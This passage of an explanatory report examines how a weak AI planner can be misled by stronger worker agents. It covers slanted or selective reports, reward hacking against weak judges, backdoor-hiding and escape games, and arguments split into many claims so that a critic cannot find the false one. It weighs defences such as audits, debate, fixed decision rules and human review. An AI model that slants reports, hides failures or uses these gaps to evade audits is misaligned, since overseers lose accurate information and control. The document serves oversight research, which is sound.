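A benchmark with a few hundred tasks is too small to reveal the difference. Now suppose the worker slants 30 percent of its reports towards the wrong plan and is otherwise as accurate as before. It recommends the right plan in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of cases, so the planner that follows is right 63 percent of the time. If the other planner spots slanted reports as often as honest mistakes, it is right in

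0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 78 percent.

Two planners with almost the same benchmark score would then differ by 15 points in use. A slanted report may be harder to spot than an honest mistake, and if so, the planner that judges reports would lose some of this advantage.

Training could make the problem worse. Judging a report takes extra reasoning and perhaps another worker's time, and when workers are honest, it gains half a point in this example. Su and colleagues and *E³-Orch* both reward their planners for keeping costs down, so a planner that learned to stop checking could score better than one that kept checking. Neither study tested whether this happened.

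Rewarding a planner for results gives it some protection against bad advice from workers. To train the faster Fugu planner, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on problems with known answers, then taught the planner to prefer the workers that did best on each kind of problem. The company trained the planner further on whole coding sessions, with a reward of 1 if the task was completed and 0 otherwise. A worker that kept giving bad advice on these tasks would lose assignments.

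That protection covers only slants that lower the training score. Suppose a worker recommends rewrites too often, but the program would pass the tests whether it was repaired or rewritten. The planner would receive the same reward either way, even if the rewrite cost the company ten times as much. A worker could also be reliable on problems with known answers but slanted on decisions such as whether to repair or rewrite a program, where nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out.

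A more precise reward would estimate how the result would have changed if the planner had received a different report. This could teach the planner which reports to discount, not only which workers tend to succeed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that methods for crediting individual messages this way were still especially rare. None of the methods it reviewed explicitly trained the decision about when to stop, which a false claim of success could also influence.

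### Which part does most harm when misled

The part of the system that most limits its success rate may cause little of the harm. Suppose the planner chooses the right plan 95 percent of the time and the workers carry it out properly 70 percent of the time. The project then succeeds 66.5 percent of the time. Perfect workers would raise this to 95 percent, and a perfect planner only to 70, so the workers limit success more. But suppose a failed subtask does 1 unit of harm, because the planner can assign it again, while a wrong plan does 50. On average, the workers' failures then do 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units of harm, and the planner's do 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units.

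A planner's mistakes tend to do more damage than a worker's because they affect every later subtask. If the test worker relies on a misleading comment in the old code, the immediate result is one bad report. If the planner then orders a rewrite based on that report, every worker starts building the wrong thing. Each may do its part perfectly, and better workers would only finish the wrong project sooner.

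Whether the planner or the workers pose the greater danger depends partly on what the workers are permitted to do. A worker that can delete a company's payment records could do irreversible damage even if the plan is sound. If the workers can change only a copy of the program, and the planner decides which changes go into use, a misled planner is the greater danger.

A planner can also stop errors from spreading, and Kim and colleagues tried to measure this effect. Errors grew to 17.2 times the level of a single agent in teams where agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, but to only 4.4 times that level in teams with a planner. Errors in which an agent overlooked earlier information were also about two-thirds less common in teams with a planner.

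The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate the extra work that coordination failures created, based on the text agents produced. They do not count wrong final answers. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Their average success rates suggest an even smaller effect for teams with a planner, which failed 53.7 percent of tasks, compared with 53.4 percent for single agents and 63 percent for agents working separately. After they accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure by itself did not significantly predict success, although it seemed to matter more on tasks that single agents already did well.

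The planner and workers in those teams were also copies of the same model, so the figures don't measure how many errors a weak planner would catch in the work of stronger models. The errors were also ordinary mistakes rather than slanted reports. Passing everything through one planner is useful if it can recognise errors, but if it can't, one misleading report can redirect the whole team.

The closest evidence on harm comes from TrustFork. In all eight of its comparisons between planners from the same family, the weaker planner ended with more harm than the stronger one, though its workers' responses were usually riskier too. Benchmark scores of trained planners can't substitute for direct evidence on harm, because a planner with a high success rate can still suffer heavy losses from rare slanted reports.

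A stronger planner would probably be harder to mislead on questions it could check. But it might also be better at pursuing a hidden aim, and keeping a weak planner could help avoid the risk of giving such a model more control. Training the weak planner to score higher avoids handing control to a stronger model, but if the planner raises its score by deferring more to the workers, it also becomes easier for them to steer.

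## Reports and checks that limit workers' influence

A company that keeps a weak planner can still change what workers must report and how their reports are checked. The most useful measures replace judgements the planner would make badly, such as whether an argument for a rewrite is sound, with tasks it can do reliably, such as comparing two numbers or noticing an empty field.

| Measure | What it mainly limits | What the planner must be able to do | Main cost |
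|---|---|---|---|
| Required report fields | Selective reporting | Notice a blank or evasive entry | Longer reports |
| Decision rule set in advance | Persuasive summaries | Apply a rule that someone else may write | Poor fit to surprises |
| Raw evidence and tests | Selective reporting, persuasive summaries | Read a program's output | Computing time, longer input |
| Random audits | Any lean that an auditor can recognise | Pick reports at random | A capable auditor's time |
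| Repeating a subtask | One worker's errors and omissions | Notice that two results differ | Twice the work |
| Opposed workers | Omissions and weak arguments | Check a specific objection | At least one more worker |
| Review by a stronger model or a person | All three routes, for a few decisions | Stop when a fixed trigger applies | Delay and expense |

### Required fields

If a report form required the number of trials and every result, a worker that passed three trials out of ten would have to lie to hide the seven failures. The form could also ask which tests the worker did not run and which options it rejected. Software can return any report with a blank field, so the planner needs almost no skill to enforce the form. The form also helps honest workers, because they can say they had no time for a test instead of leaving the planner to guess why the result is missing.

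Workers may still fill in the fields badly. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, recommends recording five things about every important choice: the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the confidence level and a "falsifier", meaning the evidence that would change the recommendation. In an audit of ten falsifiers from everyday use, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead. A weak planner might accept "If this is wrong, we lose a week" as a complete answer, even though it doesn't identify what would show that the recommendation is wrong. A narrower question, such as what share of failures in one module would justify repair, leaves less room for such answers.

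### Whether the stated reasons predict the choice

A worker can also give reasons that had no influence on its recommendation. Lumbroso proposes a two-part test to detect this. First, a reader who took no part in the work uses only the record to predict whether changing a particular fact would change the recommendation. The tester then runs the same model in two new sessions without the record, one with the original instructions and one with that fact changed, and compares the results with the prediction.

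Suppose the test worker recommends a rewrite but says it would recommend repair if one module caused nearly all the failures. The tester changes the facts so that one module does. If the worker still recommends a rewrite, the condition it stated may not have affected its recommendation. It may, for example, recommend rewrites whatever it finds. The tester also changes something irrelevant, such as the program's colour scheme. If the recommendation then changes, it may depend on something the worker did not mention, or the worker may be inconsistent.

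A worker can pass this test and still give bad advice, because the test shows only that the record predicts its choices. For example, a worker that openly recommended rewriting every program over ten years old would pass. Failure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias, since a new session may lack some of the original context.

The planner needs no special ability for this test, because a separate reader makes the prediction. The test could be expensive, though. A worker that spends an hour in the payment program gets most of its facts from the code, so the tester would have to alter a copy of the program and pay for more hours of work. Lumbroso therefore suggests testing only a sample of his records, which number more than a thousand, but he has not yet run the test.

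### A rule set before the results arrive

The planner can also choose a decision rule before it reads any reports. In the payment example, the rule might be to repair the date module if it causes at least 80 percent of the failures and the repair costs less than half as much as a new program. The module causes 27 of the 31 failures, or 87 percent, and repairing it costs $30,000, compared with $400,000 for a new program. The planner therefore chooses the repair, however well a worker argues for a new program.

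Writing a good rule takes more skill than applying one, so a person or a stronger model might write it. The rule should specify the tests, because otherwise a worker could choose lenient ones. Workers should not see the thresholds, because they could then prove just enough to meet them. The rule's writer may also overlook something important, such as a security hole that makes the old program unusable, so the rule needs an exception that sends unforeseen cases for review.

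The best evidence for this measure is indirect. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people relied less on an AI's bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it, although they preferred designs without this requirement. The investment agents described earlier made far fewer false claims once they had a fixed standard of proof, but they also missed more real signals.

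### Evidence in place of summaries

Even weak models do better with the original evidence than with someone else's account of it, at least when the evidence is short. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), model judges answered questions about science-fiction stories. They were right 92.5 percent of the time when they could read the story, but 76 percent when they could only follow a debate about it between two other models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that every judge they tested, including the weakest, did best with the source text.

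Those stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long, and the payment program may be far longer. A planner that cannot read all of it could still use short extracts that software has verified. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program marked a quotation as genuine only if it matched the story exactly. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judges in that experiment did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Removing a worker's commentary may therefore help the planner, even if the commentary contains useful reasoning.

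Test results are even easier to use. The software that runs the agents could run all 400 tests after a worker finishes and attach a list of failures by module. This would have exposed the problem with the date module whatever the worker wrote. But a test measures only what its author chose to measure, so the worker whose plan is in question should not write it. Checking also takes time. In TrustFork, fresh checks before each change had mixed results and more than doubled the time per task in one harness.

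### How often to audit

Audits can discourage slanted reports without covering all of them. Suppose a worker gains g from a slanted report that nobody catches and loses L from one that an auditor catches. If the auditor checks each report with probability p and recognises every slant it sees, the worker's average gain from slanting is

(1 − p)g − pL.

This is negative if p is greater than g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 9, the auditor must check more than 10 percent of reports.

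Real auditors miss some slanted reports and wrongly flag some honest ones. If an audit catches a share d of the slanted reports it checks and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, the required rate becomes

p > g / [dg + (d − f)L].

To deter slanting, an auditor that catches half of slanted reports and never flags an honest one must check more than 20 percent of reports. If it also flags a tenth of the honest reports it checks, the threshold rises to 24 percent. An auditor that flags honest and slanted reports equally often cannot deter slanting, however many reports it checks, because honesty does not lower the worker's risk of being flagged.

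The planner could be a poor auditor, so it can leave auditing to a stronger model or a person with access to the full transcript. A program can choose which reports to audit after they arrive. The main requirement is that workers cannot predict which reports the auditor will read.

The worker must also incur the loss L. A model that writes one report and stops loses nothing when an auditor rejects the report a day later. Developers can impose the loss in training by lowering the reward for slanted reports, which makes the model less likely to write them in future. A company that uses other developers' closed models cannot do this, but it can stop using the models that fail audits most often. This selection works even if the prospect of losing assignments does not change how the models behave.

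*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that training can overcome other influences on a model. Rewards from a judge made the model's answers more accurate even when it was prompted to behave in a misaligned way. However, as in the earlier example of hidden collusion, penalties may teach workers to conceal a slant if auditors catch it too rarely.

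### Which claim to check

Sometimes the planner can make only one check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how to use it. In their model, a speaker knows several facts and wants a request accepted regardless of what those facts are. The listener hears the speaker's claims, checks one fact and accepts or rejects the request. The best rule for choosing what to check and when to accept is the one that leads to the fewest wrong decisions, given that the speaker will exploit it.

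Suppose the rewrite has speed and safety scores between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely, and the rewrite is the right plan if the scores add up to at least 1. If the planner ignores the worker, checks speed and accepts any score of at least 0.5, it will be wrong a quarter of the time. Asking the worker for both scores and checking one at random does no better. Half of all rewrites are bad, and the worker can make any of them look good by lying about one score. The check misses that lie half the time.

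The best rule here lets the worker choose which score to prove, but accepts the rewrite only if that score is at least 2/3. The planner then makes a mistake one time in six, which Glazer and Rubinstein prove is the lowest rate any rule can achieve. The planner wrongly rejects rewrites with two fairly good scores, such as 0.6 and 0.6, and wrongly accepts some with one high score and one very low one, such as 0.7 and 0.1.

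Random checking can produce fewer errors than a fixed standard. Suppose a rewrite is right if at least two of the three findings on tests, cost and security support it, and each independently has an even chance of doing so. The planner should ask the worker to name two supporting findings, then check one of them at random. A worker with only one supporting finding will pass the check half the time. Three of the eight combinations have exactly one supporting finding, so the planner is wrong with probability 3/8 × 1/2, or about 19 percent. Without random choice, its lowest possible error rate is 25 percent.

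For problems with two facts, the best rule has an error rate of at most 1/3. If a share δ of requests should be accepted, rejecting every request is wrong with probability δ, and checking a random claim is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never above 1/3.

The model has no penalties, and a worker that fails the check does not get its plan. These rules could therefore work on a worker that will never write another report, whereas the audit condition depends on later consequences. But the rules require the planner to check one claim without error, and someone must know how the facts determine the right plan. The results are proofs about ideal reasoners, so they do not show how well a language model would apply the rules.

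### Repeating a subtask

A second worker can repeat a subtask without seeing the first worker's report. If the first worker left failed trials out of its report, the second may find similar failures. The planner can easily notice that the two results differ, but it then has to resolve the conflict, and weak planners often do this badly.

Results that agree may share an error, in which case their agreement adds much less confidence than it seems to. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, found that the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time, while the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time and cost three times as much.

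Using different models seems to help more than using more copies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. About half the judges had instructions to start from a false belief, so accuracy was low throughout. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven that combined different models and personas, but not in panels of seven copies. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

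Requiring panels of three copies to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer. The copies were judges rather than workers investigating a program, but the result suggests that a planner should collect separate findings instead of asking workers to agree on one.

### One advocate or two

Another option is to have one worker argue for the rewrite while another looks for reasons to reject it. AI safety researchers study a similar arrangement called debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer that may be wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges could not read the story, just as a planner may be unable to inspect the payment program. They gave these percentages of correct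 answers:

| Help available | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| One advocate | 54 | 78 |
| Two opposed advocates | 76 | 88 |

The single advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. Making this advocate more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it. A strong worker's skill may therefore help the planner if an equally strong worker argues the other side.

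In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Across these tasks, judges were more accurate with two advocates than with one. But when weak judges could see the whole problem, they did little or no better with a debate than alone, and the weakest judge did better alone. The strongest judge's own faulty reasoning caused 11 of the 12 errors examined in logic debates. The losing side had often identified the flaw, but the judge did not use the objection.

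When a single advocate could choose its own answer, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones. This matters for planners because a worker normally reports its own conclusion rather than an assigned side.

### When an opponent helps a weak judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They had models play four games as overseer or opponent, then calculated the chance of success if each overseen model in turn became the overseer of a stronger one. They set the total gap at 400 points on a ranking of general ability, where users would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rates were:

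| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden enemy in a group (Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge guessing between two answers is right about half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. The trends with capability are more informative. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, greater capability helped the model hiding a backdoor more than the model looking for it. If the same holds for planners, a company should prefer checks in which the worker's extra skill gives it little advantage.

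*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement on programming problems and visual puzzles. One strong model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic's response to the proposer's raised the weak judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

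The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31 percent with one. The judge had begun summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could check both conditions with its own planner before relying on a critic.

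A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, a second advocate for the proposed answer did not help as much as a critic. A planner would therefore gain more from one worker that looks for faults in the rewrite than from two that recommend it, and the argument need not be long.

A critic can also improve workers during training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the reward came from known answers.

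The critic also needed a length limit. In early runs, its messages grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting its messages to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain complicated faults. A planner sensitive to length might need the same limit on reports from both sides.

Carro and colleagues found less benefit for weak AI judges. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 percent. Those judges could answer many of the questions without help, whereas a planner that has never seen the payment program has less accuracy to lose by listening to two sides. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a very weak planner can judge their argument.

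### Flaws that neither side exposes

Opposed workers cannot correct an error they share, and both may benefit from keeping quiet about a flaw. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their debate experiment assumed the two sides would compete. Using different models, giving the critic its own access to the code and rewarding it for valid objections should reduce these risks, but none of these steps guarantees that the critic will find the flaw.

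A critic may also know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an advocate that divides a question into many smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, so that neither side can feasibly find the false one. A worker might defend a rewrite with a hundred linked claims about the old program. If the critic must name a faulty claim to win, it loses even though the conclusion is wrong.

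The paper's solution is to let the critic estimate the probability that each claim is true instead of identifying the false one. If each of a hundred independent claims had a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. The planner could then see that the argument was doubtful without knowing where it failed. The full method continues the debate over the estimates and rewards both sides in every round. The method is theoretical, and a weak planner would still need reliable estimates. A simpler precaution is to reject any argument for an expensive plan if the argument depends on more steps than someone can check.

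### Review before irreversible decisions

The planner should leave a few decisions to a stronger model or a person. Suppose a plan has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a reviewer would catch 60 percent of wrong plans, and a wrong plan would lose the company 50 units. Ignoring false alarms, a review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.5 units. If the company could undo the plan for 1 unit, the review would save only 0.03 units.

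A fixed list of actions, such as deleting payment records or switching customers to the new program, should require a reviewer's approval. Review shouldn't depend on the planner's own doubt, because a planner that a worker has steered may have none. Software can enforce the list by withholding permission until the reviewer approves. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly recommends using automatic checks wherever possible and reserving people for decisions rather than code changes, because decisions are less frequent.

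A stronger model can review a plan quickly, but it may make the same errors as the workers, especially if it comes from the same model family. Using it as a reviewer also gives a strong model some control, which the company may have chosen a weak planner to avoid. Limiting the reviewer to a few approvals keeps that control small.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. If the planner sends the reviewer only its own summary of the workers' reports, the reviewer knows even less than the planner does. The system should send the test results and transcripts directly to the reviewer, along with the strongest argument against the plan.

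People seem to benefit from hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about a scientific or technological topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, but talking to a single advocate did not improve it (51 percent before, 49 percent after). Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. The participants were non-experts choosing between two answers, and even the best result left 35 percent of verdicts wrong.

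Style can also sway human reviewers. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the techniques might have less effect in ordinary reports. A reviewer of the payment plan could reduce the risk by looking at the test results before reading either side's argument.

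Human attention is also limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of leading AI companies using debate or similar oversight methods in production, and no research on extending human review to large volumes of AI output. A company with hundreds of workers would have to select few enough decisions for review that people could examine each one properly.
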